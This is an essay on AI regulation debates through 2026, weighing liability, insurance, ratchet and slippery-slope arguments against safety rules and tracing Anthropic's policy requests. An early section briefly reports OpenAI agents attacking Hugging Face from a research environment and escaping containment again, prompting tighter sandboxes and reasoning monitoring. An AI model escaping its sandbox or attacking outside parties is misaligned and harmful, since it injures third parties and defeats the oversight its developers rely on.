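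Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. If ten families were each owed $20 million, that sum would cover at most about 16% of the total, and less if other creditors were paid first. The bankruptcy may have had causes besides the lawsuits, but it shows how little money a fashionable AI company may have left for people it has injured.

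OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence for Sacks's view. No agency ordered the company to stop training or to add the new controls that followed, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The controls included closer monitoring of the reasoning its models write down during training and evaluation, and tighter sandboxes to keep the models off the internet.

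But market pressure was unusually strong in this case, because the victim was a well-known company, people could trace the attack to OpenAI, and the story alarmed its customers as well as the public. A model that helped someone steal unnoticed from a thousand small businesses would put much less pressure on its developer. The new controls also came after the harm and didn't fully work, since agents escaped again in September and OpenAI had to pause a second time. OpenAI also had a legal reason to be careful, as well as a commercial one. It had just rated a model "critical" under its own safety framework, and SB 53, in force since January, lets California fine a large developer that breaks its framework.

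By late November, companies seemed to be holding back more than one model. Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Withholding a model costs a company sales, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech. But a withheld model faces no pressure from customers, and the company can still use it to write code and build its successor. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a research environment, before launch. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

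Restraint may also be good business, as Sacks suggested. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race for the biggest models is the best sales pitch. Amodei said at the September conference that companies are using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. If so, developers could earn a great deal by helping customers get more from existing models. A slowdown for this reason needs no law, but it will end when faster development becomes more profitable, whether or not the models are safe by then.

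Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause alone is the clearest evidence against relying on voluntary action. Its safety framework had required it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors raced ahead. He may be right, but his reasoning is also an admission that competition can make even the company that talks most about safety abandon an expensive precaution. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise thinks that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

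Anthropic still takes smaller steps voluntarily, such as admitting METR, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) devotes a section to the company's latest ones. But hosting an evaluator costs very little compared with a year's delay. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" turned to the US government. They evidently did not think pressure on their own employers would be enough, even though AI developers compete fiercely to hire them and they can see what customers can't.

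### Courts, contracts and insurers

Sacks's position depends on AI companies having to pay for the harm they cause, but American law ensures this less reliably than he implies. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software companies usually disclaim all liability in the long contracts their users accept. Courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still uphold them for software. It is also often hard to prove that a program caused a physical injury, and lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in writing software.

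Outsiders like Hugging Face have signed no such contract, so a disclaimer would not bind them. But American courts seldom award product-liability damages for purely financial losses, and most of the damage from a cyberattack is financial. The "massive product-liability exposure" that Sacks warned AI companies about could therefore be rather small, unless an attack injured people or destroyed property.

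The effect of liability also depends on what a victim has to prove. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, so it has a reason to look for safeguards that no judge would have thought to demand. LawAI's argument that liability can encourage the best precautions, and not just reasonable ones, therefore applies mainly to strict liability.

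The European Union is about to try this. From December 9, 2026, its new product liability rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Developers cannot avoid the rules by contract, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the developer refuses to hand over relevant evidence. The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. But in many countries, a developer may escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defense could be important for models whose behavior surprises their developers.

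The European rules only partly resemble what Sacks recommends, though Constantin presents them as the same choice. Sacks offers liability as a substitute for regulation, whereas the EU uses it to supplement the AI Act. Only individuals can claim under the new rules, so Hugging Face could not have used them to recover its losses even if it had been attacked after December 9.

Insurance could make up for some of these weaknesses. If developers had to insure themselves against large accidents, victims could collect more than the company owned. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect models and charge careless developers more. Safety would then save developers money, and no official would have to decide which tests a model needed.

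In November 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. Verisk, which writes standard insurance contracts, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

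Insurers are nervous because one AI failure could hit many of their customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million through an AI error. The insurer's expected payout is $100 million. If the errors are independent, it will hardly ever have to pay more than $130 million. But if all the businesses use the same model, and any failure hits all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the shared failure might ruin an insurer that could easily survive independent errors.

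These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and they could do some good. A hospital that can't insure an AI system may refuse to buy it until the developer offers better evidence of safety or agrees to pay for accidents. But the exclusions are a bad sign for anyone hoping insurers will police the worst risks, since an insurer has no reason to inspect a risk it doesn't cover. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance but caps their liability. The cap made private investment possible and left the public to bear the rest of the risk.

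### Regulators make mistakes too

Even if a market supplies too little safety, a regulator would not necessarily do better, because it could require too much or the wrong kind. In the example of the $2 billion safeguards, society gains if the chance of disaster without them is 1%. If that chance is 0.1%, the safeguards prevent only $0.5 billion in expected harm, and a law requiring them would waste $1.5 billion. Nobody knows the true chance, and an official who doesn't pay for unnecessary tests may prefer to assume the worst.

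*Law Proofing the Future* makes the case for leaving such problems to the courts. It argues that general laws adapt well to new technology because judges apply them one case at a time, while legislators have to forecast how the technology will develop. A statute that names a particular test may be obsolete within a year, but a duty to take reasonable care can change with the state of the art without a new vote in the legislature.

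Liability also suits companies of different sizes, according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), because it grows with what a product does, while the cost of an audit is fixed. (Its author, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, says that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of it.) This is true of everyday faults, since a startup with a hundred customers can injure only so many of them, but not of a model that helps someone start a pandemic, because the number of deaths doesn't depend on the developer's sales. The column also suggests that Amodei left product liability out of his September essay because it would cost Anthropic money. But in 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to make SB 1047 rely more on liability after a catastrophe.

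Some of the courts' own failings ought to worry accelerationists. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* warns that an unchecked liability system could "subsume AI". It begins with Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California. In 2014 a hose broke and soaked him with the weedkiller Roundup, and he later developed cancer. In 2018 a jury awarded him $289 million, which judges eventually cut to about $20 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency had found the product's main ingredient unlikely to cause cancer, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency had called it a probable cause. An AI developer that faced juries in every state could find their decisions harder to predict than the results of a published test.

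The verdict also came four years after the accident. That delay is tolerable for a weedkiller, whose formula changes slowly, but an AI developer may replace its models several times before a court decides whether the first one was defective. Judges can also adapt the law only after someone suffers harm and sues, which offers no protection against a disaster that leaves nobody able to sue.

Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than officials about a risk and its remedies, and it saves money because courts act only when something goes wrong. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. He concluded that a mixture of the two is often best. AI companies know far more than officials, which favors liability for most products. But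 no company could pay for the largest harms, which favors regulation for a few dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

That division would leave most of the industry as free as Sacks wants, but he would have to say what should happen in the few cases where a developer could not pay the damages it owed. Congress could make liability a more credible substitute for testing before release by requiring frontier developers to carry insurance and forbidding them to disclaim responsibility in their contracts, though both measures would be new regulation.

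## Does precaution always expand once it is admitted?

Suppose Congress left most AI products to the courts and required testing only for a few dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. Many accelerationists would still object, because they expect the list of dangers to grow and seldom shrink. If they are right, adopting even a good rule can be a mistake, because worse rules will follow it.

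### Why rules might grow

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of this process in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. The government takes on new powers during a war or depression and gives up many of them afterward, but not all, so each crisis leaves it permanently larger. Higgs calls this the ratchet effect. In an article for Econlib, he puts US government spending at 7.5% of GDP in 1913, 12.1% in 1920 and 27% in 1960. Some wartime measures also lasted for decades, such as New York City's rent controls from the Second World War. Another Econlib article finds the same pattern in government surveillance after September 11, 2001, and in the Dodd-Frank Act.

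Spending would be a poor measure of AI regulation. A testing office with a hundred employees would barely show up in the federal budget, but it could stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Higgs allows for this by distinguishing the size of government from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and from its power to make people obey. He also thinks a crisis changes the people who work on it. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he quotes the biographer Godfrey Hodgson, who wrote that government service in the Second World War gave a generation of ambitious Americans a taste for power. They took their wartime contacts and beliefs back to their law offices and classrooms.

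Higgs himself lists several other possible causes of the growth of government. Cities needed sewers and paved streets, more people got the vote, and governments found it easier to tax wages than farm produce. Government might therefore have grown a good deal without the wars.

His theory is also awkward for accelerationists, because if a crisis produces rules that last for decades, even someone who cares only about speed has a strong reason to prevent it. A one-week safety test saves as much time as it takes, on average, if it cuts the chance of a ten-year stall by about 0.2 percentage points. If the stall would last forty years, a cut of about 0.05 points is enough. Anyone who believes in the ratchet therefore has a strong reason to accept that accidents can set AI back for a long time, which is one of the main premises of the argument that safety enables progress.

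Critics of regulation often add that officials get the blame for accidents but not for lost benefits. If an official approves a model that causes a disaster, there will be hearings and headlines. If the official delays a model that would have helped cure a disease, the patients will probably never know what they missed. Suppose that releasing a model is worth *B* to society, and that it has a probability *p* of causing an accident that costs *H*. Society gains from the release when

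*p* × *H* < *B*.

If the official gives lost benefits only a fraction *w* of their true weight, the official will approve the model only when

*p* × *H* < *w* × *B*.

If the benefit is $1 billion and an accident would cost $100 billion, society should accept an accident risk of up to 1%. An official who counts lost benefits at a twentieth of their value will refuse any risk above 0.05%.

Amodei makes a related complaint about medicine in his June 2026 essay. He writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, partly because the system is built on the assumption that new drugs often fail and are often unsafe. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. This suggests that he doesn't favor precaution everywhere, but it also makes it harder for him to dismiss the fear that an AI regulator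 would become just as cautious. One difference is that AI investors run a super PAC to defend the technology, while patients who might gain from an unapproved drug seldom have one.

### How one rule leads to another

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any case in which a decision you may like makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about one you oppose. Pointing to a clear line between a disclosure law and a ban on AI therefore doesn't answer the worry that the first will lead to the second, because other people will decide where to draw that line.

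On this definition, a rule with a net benefit of *G* is worth supporting only if

*G* > *q* × *K*,

where *K* is the cost of the later rule and *q* is how much the first rule raises its probability. Suppose a disclosure law is worth $1 billion, and a licensing system that might follow would cost $50 billion. If the disclosure law makes licensing 1 percentage point more likely, it is still worth having. If it makes licensing 5 points more likely, it isn't.

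Volokh's clearest example is a hypothetical plan to put video cameras on street lamps. In it, 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. If 30% of each pro-camera group think the cameras cost too much, a proposal for cameras with face recognition would get only 42% of the vote, but plain cameras would pass with 56%. Once the government has paid for the cameras, their cost no longer matters, and a proposal to add face recognition wins with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the face recognition they feared by voting for the cameras.

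An AI testing office could have the same effect. Once the government has hired the testers and bought the computers, blocking the models that fail would cost little more. Amodei is open about wanting early measures to make later ones easier. He writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates have so far backed policies, such as transparency laws, that keep options open or "tee up a fast reaction in the future".

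A new rule can also change what people consider extreme. Volokh's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of a ban on small, cheap handguns. A ban on all handguns seems like a large step before that law passes, but afterwards it becomes the middle option between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. Similarly, mandatory testing of AI looks drastic beside a disclosure law but moderate beside a ban on superintelligence. And if AI companies responded to a disclosure law with vague, useless documents, some voters who never wanted the law might support a tougher one because they dislike seeing companies flout it.

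Volokh doesn't think a first step inevitably leads to further ones. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want cameras with face recognition, and voters at each extreme prefer plain cameras to the other extreme. The middle group can then join one side to approve cameras and the other to block face recognition. The slope becomes slippery only when enough people like the middle position least. On The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog where he republished the article, he describes people's tolerance of small changes as a plausible mechanism "but far from a certain one". An accelerationist who opposes SB 53 as a first step should therefore be able to say who opposed mandatory testing before the law passed and would support it now because of the law.

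### From dangerous models to political speech

Andreessen's version of the slippery slope is about what chatbots may tell people. In his June 2023 essay on the a16z website, he grants that every country bans some content and almost every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a system exists for suppressing even an obvious falsehood, such as "the Pope is dead", government agencies and activists will demand that it suppress much more. He thinks this has been happening on social media for a decade, and he expects the fight over AI to matter far more because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

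Fortune (2023) pointed out that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. The following month, Amodei provided some support for Andreessen's fear when he asked a Senate subcommittee for mandatory safety tests. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he gave priority to national security risks such as biological weapons, but added that the tests "could also cover other concerns such as bias, potential to create misinformation", as well as privacy, child safety and copyright. Under a law like that, an official could have held back a chatbot because of its answers about an election. Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, suggested this wider scope at the start, before activists had to push for it.

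The proposals have since become narrower on this point. Amodei's June 2026 essay proposes limiting the government's power to four dangers, none of which concerns political opinions, and protecting against political favoritism. The California, New York and Illinois laws define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage.

The warnings have continued anyway. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, quotes Hemingway, a conservative journalist, as saying that the people behind the alarm want "ongoing censorship and control" after Trump leaves office. This is a claim about motive, and a clause that let a regulator judge a chatbot's political answers would be much better evidence.

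The government that repealed Biden's rules has also put pressure on those answers. In July 2025, Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else, but those that want federal contracts now have a reason to adjust their chatbots' politics, even without a safety law. Defeating every AI safety bill would therefore not stop politicians from trying to influence the opinions AI expresses.

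A constitutional right may offer better protection. Volokh argues that people can accept a small restriction more safely when such a right prevents a large one. If US courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, the First Amendment will make it hard to extend a rule about biological weapons to politics. People in countries with weaker speech protections have more reason to share Andreessen's worry.

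### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main changes and proposals since Biden's executive order on AI.

| Date | Event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Joe Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government | Expansion |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Expansion |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Expansion blocked |
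| January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's order | Contraction |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, without SB 1047's shutdown duty or its ban on dangerous releases | Expansion, but narrower than the vetoed bill |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months | Proposed delay |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act in return for amendments that narrow it | Expansion, but narrower than the original bill |
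| June 2026 | The Trump administration temporarily limits foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 | Expansion, then contraction |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, which adds yearly audits from 2028 | Expansion |
| July 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed expansion |
| September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence | Proposed expansion |
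| October 2026 | Trump announces a federal AI task force | Possible expansion |

Trump's repeal in January 2025 is enough to refute the claim that precaution *always* expands. It doesn't refute Higgs, who says only that the forces he describes favor bigger government "not always but as a rule". He complains that some economists rejected his theory because it was not "a flawless law of history". His complaint is fair, but a claim about a tendency also needs a test. Otherwise its supporters can count every new rule as evidence and dismiss every repeal as an exception.

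Counting the rows can't show whether precaution always expands, because governments had very few rules specific to advanced AI in 2022, so the first changes were bound to be mostly additions. A veto also differs from a repeal because it stops a rule before it takes effect. The bills on shutdown powers and superintelligence have not become law, but they support the accelerationist warning that AI executives who ask for regulation can't stop lawmakers from proposing something much broader. Reason makes this argument and reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow down or shut down AI systems that the government considers powerful.

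Whether precaution seems to expand also depends on the starting date. From 2025 on, California required disclosure, New York demanded faster incident reports and Illinois added audits, which looks like a ratchet. It looks less like one if the history starts in 2024 with SB 1047, which included audits, a shutdown duty and a ban on dangerous releases. Legislators abandoned that bill and have since recovered only some of it.

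A fairer test is what officials do when they revisit an existing rule. So far they have mostly loosened the rules. Trump repealed Biden's order after 15 months, New York narrowed the RAISE Act before it took effect, the European Commission sought a delay, and the limits on Fable 5 were temporary. These cases count against even the weaker claim that precaution tends to expand. But all of these rules were new, and Higgs's ratchet works over decades.

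### An administration that opposed regulation

Trump's second term was at first the clearest exception to the ratchet. The repeal was followed by Vance's speech in Paris and an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. But by June 2026 Trump had signed an executive order that, in Amodei's view, moved "incrementally towards a greater role for government in AI". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and require testing. The same month, according to Kahn, the administration limited foreign access to Fable 5.

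Trump's statements then shifted repeatedly. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, but two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

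Higgs's theory explains part of this. Even a government that dislikes regulation may acquire new powers and offices when a danger starts to look real. Yet the administration gave up the power it used over Fable 5, at least for now, and the accord was voluntary. The task force is most likely to last. If it gains permanent staff and legal powers, and keeps them through a few quiet years, it will fit Higgs's account well.

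Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. If they pass an AI safety law, accelerationists will have a better test of whether precaution always expands, because they can see whether a later Republican Congress repeals the law or leaves it alone.

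### Anthropic's changing requests

Anthropic's behavior in 2026 is the best evidence for the claim that precaution keeps growing. In an essay that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) dates to January 26, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were the right place to start. Less than five months later, he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and stricter requests followed in September and November.

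An accelerationist can point out that Amodei asked for stronger laws before he could have learned from the earlier ones that disclosure was too weak. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he hoped transparency laws would reveal how serious the risks of uncontrolled AI were, so that later laws could focus on the dangers with good evidence behind them. When he asked for more in June, SB 53 had been in force for about five months, the RAISE Act had not taken effect, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away.

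Amodei cited the performance of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which he said had shown that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks. In September, he cited faster AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face, so each new request came with a new reason. He had also written in January that "if truly strong evidence of risks emerges, then rules should be proportionately strong". Announcing this principle in advance and then following it makes him look less like someone inventing excuses. But he decides for himself what counts as strong evidence, so the principle gives outsiders only limited protection.

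The requests look different if one starts earlier than 2026.

| Date | What Anthropic or Amodei asked for | Compared with the request before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Safety tests that new models must pass before release | |
| July 2024 | Removal of most enforcement before a harm occurs from SB 1047 | Milder |
| 2025 to January 2026 | Transparency laws | Milder than the 2023 tests |
| June 2026 | Outside tests for four dangers, with a government power to block releases | Stricter |
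| September 2026 | A coordinated slowdown | Stricter |
| November 2026 | A federal law that includes speed limits on AI improving itself | Stricter, because it would be binding |

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei compared AI models to cars and airplanes, as he did again in June 2026. He said that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary, but he hoped they would instead speed up safety research as companies raced to be the first able to release the next generation of AI safely.

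The testimony creates two difficulties for Amodei. In his June essay, he says that Anthropic ultimately settled on transparency as the right approach for 2023 and 2024, but doesn't mention that he had asked the Senate for mandatory tests. In his September essay, he says that slowing AI down "made little sense" in 2023, when he had told senators that a slowdown might be necessary. These statements are compatible if he meant that testing might slow AI down in 2023 and that researchers had little use for extra time then, but he should have explained the difference.

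The testimony is also a problem for accelerationists who say that transparency laws led Anthropic to want more, because Amodei had publicly said he wanted more two years before any of those laws passed. The laws may still make stricter ones easier to pass, as Volokh's theory suggests. The testimony better supports the charge that Anthropic asked for modest laws because it couldn't get the ones it preferred. Since 2023, Amodei has also narrowed the range of harms he wants to test for, but he now wants stronger measures against the remaining dangers.

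In November Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If his requests had simply been getting more extreme, a pause would have been an obvious next step, especially since a senator was proposing to ban superintelligence.

Anthropic also asks for a law stricter than the rule it has set for itself. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, citing Reuters, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, and a law would avoid this by making all of them wait. This is a reply to critics who might see Anthropic as demanding sacrifices that it won't make itself. Anthropic also said it would delay an early stage of training its next model by at least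 six weeks, which is a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait.

### Mission creep or a response to danger?

Accelerationists explain the growing requests as mission creep, in which an organization keeps enlarging its task because it wants more influence or because each success makes the next step easier. Amodei says he asked for more because AI has become more dangerous. A real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, supports his explanation but doesn't refute the ratchet. Higgs's theory also starts with real emergencies, such as the Second World War, which led to rent control in New York. The ratchet claim depends on whether the new powers end when the emergency does.

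A stricter request made just after an incident is poor evidence for either mission creep or a response to danger, because both explanations predict it. Suppose you consider the two equally likely. After a serious incident, you might expect a stricter request with a probability of 95% under mission creep and 90% if Anthropic is responding to danger. The request would then raise the probability of mission creep only from 50% to about 51%. In a quiet year, you might expect a stricter request with a probability of 60% under mission creep but only 10% if Anthropic is responding to danger, so the same request would raise the probability of mission creep to about 86%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it was hard to settle the argument in 2026, when there were many incidents.

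Evidence from years with few new signs of danger would be much more useful, especially if researchers tracked which harms the rules covered. Mission creep should extend the rules to harms that have little to do with the original danger, such as offensive jokes or copyright infringement, whereas a response to danger should tighten the rules on the same few harms. Anthropic's requests since 2023 look more like a response to danger on this point, although the kill switch and superintelligence bills show that legislators can go further than Anthropic wants.

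It would also help to compare places that passed an early rule with similar places that didn't. If one law leads to another, states with disclosure laws should later adopt stricter rules more often than other states with the same worries. Illinois is weak evidence against this, because it adopted disclosure and audits in a single act without first passing a milder law of its own. But its legislators could copy California's thresholds, so California's law may have made theirs easier to write.

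The strongest test of whether precaution always expands would be how Anthropic responds when a risk shrinks. For example, defenders might use AI to repair old software so well that new models pose little extra cybersecurity risk. It would be hard to accuse Anthropic of mission creep if it then asked the government to drop its cybersecurity tests, but the accusation would look much stronger if the company found another reason to keep them. Amodei could make the judgment fairer by stating now what evidence would persuade him to give up each of the four tests.

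### Sunset clauses and fixed scopes

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This addresses the ratchet directly, because inaction ends the rule instead of keeping it. Supporters have to show that the rule is still useful, and opponents no longer need a majority to repeal it.

Sunset clauses have sometimes worked in the United States. A ten-year federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Congress also set expiry dates for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and renewed them repeatedly before some lapsed in 2020. A law with a sunset clause can still last a long time. If each renewal has a four-in-five chance of passing, a law has about an even chance of being renewed three times in a row.

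Expiry dates can also harm safety. A rule against AI-assisted biological weapons might lapse during a budget dispute, even if almost everyone wanted to keep it. Each renewal would give companies another chance to weaken the rule, and a company that expected the rule to expire might delay spending on compliance. Legislators could reduce these problems by renewing each test separately and requiring a public review of the evidence a year before it expires. A term of two or three years seems sensible for AI, because the technology changes so fast that the thresholds will need updating anyway.

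Disclosure laws could help with those reviews. Volokh warns that information can make the next restriction easier to impose, but it can also make repeal easier to justify. If three years of incident reports show no serious problem of a certain kind, opponents of the rule will have much better evidence than they have now. Without the reports, both sides would have to rely on the companies' word.

A fixed scope, such as Amodei's list of four dangers, offers a different kind of protection. The list is weaker than a constitutional right, since a later Congress could extend it by an ordinary vote, but legislators would have to do so in public. Some of the four dangers are much easier to define than others. Testers can check whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. It is harder to say when automated research becomes dangerous, because almost every powerful model speeds up research of some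 kind. That part of the list could come to cover more models without any change to the law.

Amodei's November proposal also makes it easier for state rules to grow than to shrink. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could add to its requirements in most areas but not reduce them. If each of the fifty states independently had a 5% chance of adding a stricter rule in a given year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would do so. A developer that sells in every state might then have to follow the strictest rule. Amodei wants a floor because he considers the situation urgent and thinks Congress may be too slow to deal with a new danger, but accelerationists are right that this design favors expansion.

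Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which most voters like a modest rule but reject it because some of them fear what will come next. Firm limits can solve this by making the modest rule safe to accept. Accelerationists who can live with disclosure might support a federal law that expired after three years, covered only a few defined dangers and kept states from adding to it in those areas. Safety advocates who want only disclosure should find that trade easy to accept. Amodei would find it much harder, because the limits that would reassure his opponents would also slow the response he wants to prepare. He wrote in June that policymakers should be "laying the foundations to ramp up our response even more quickly".
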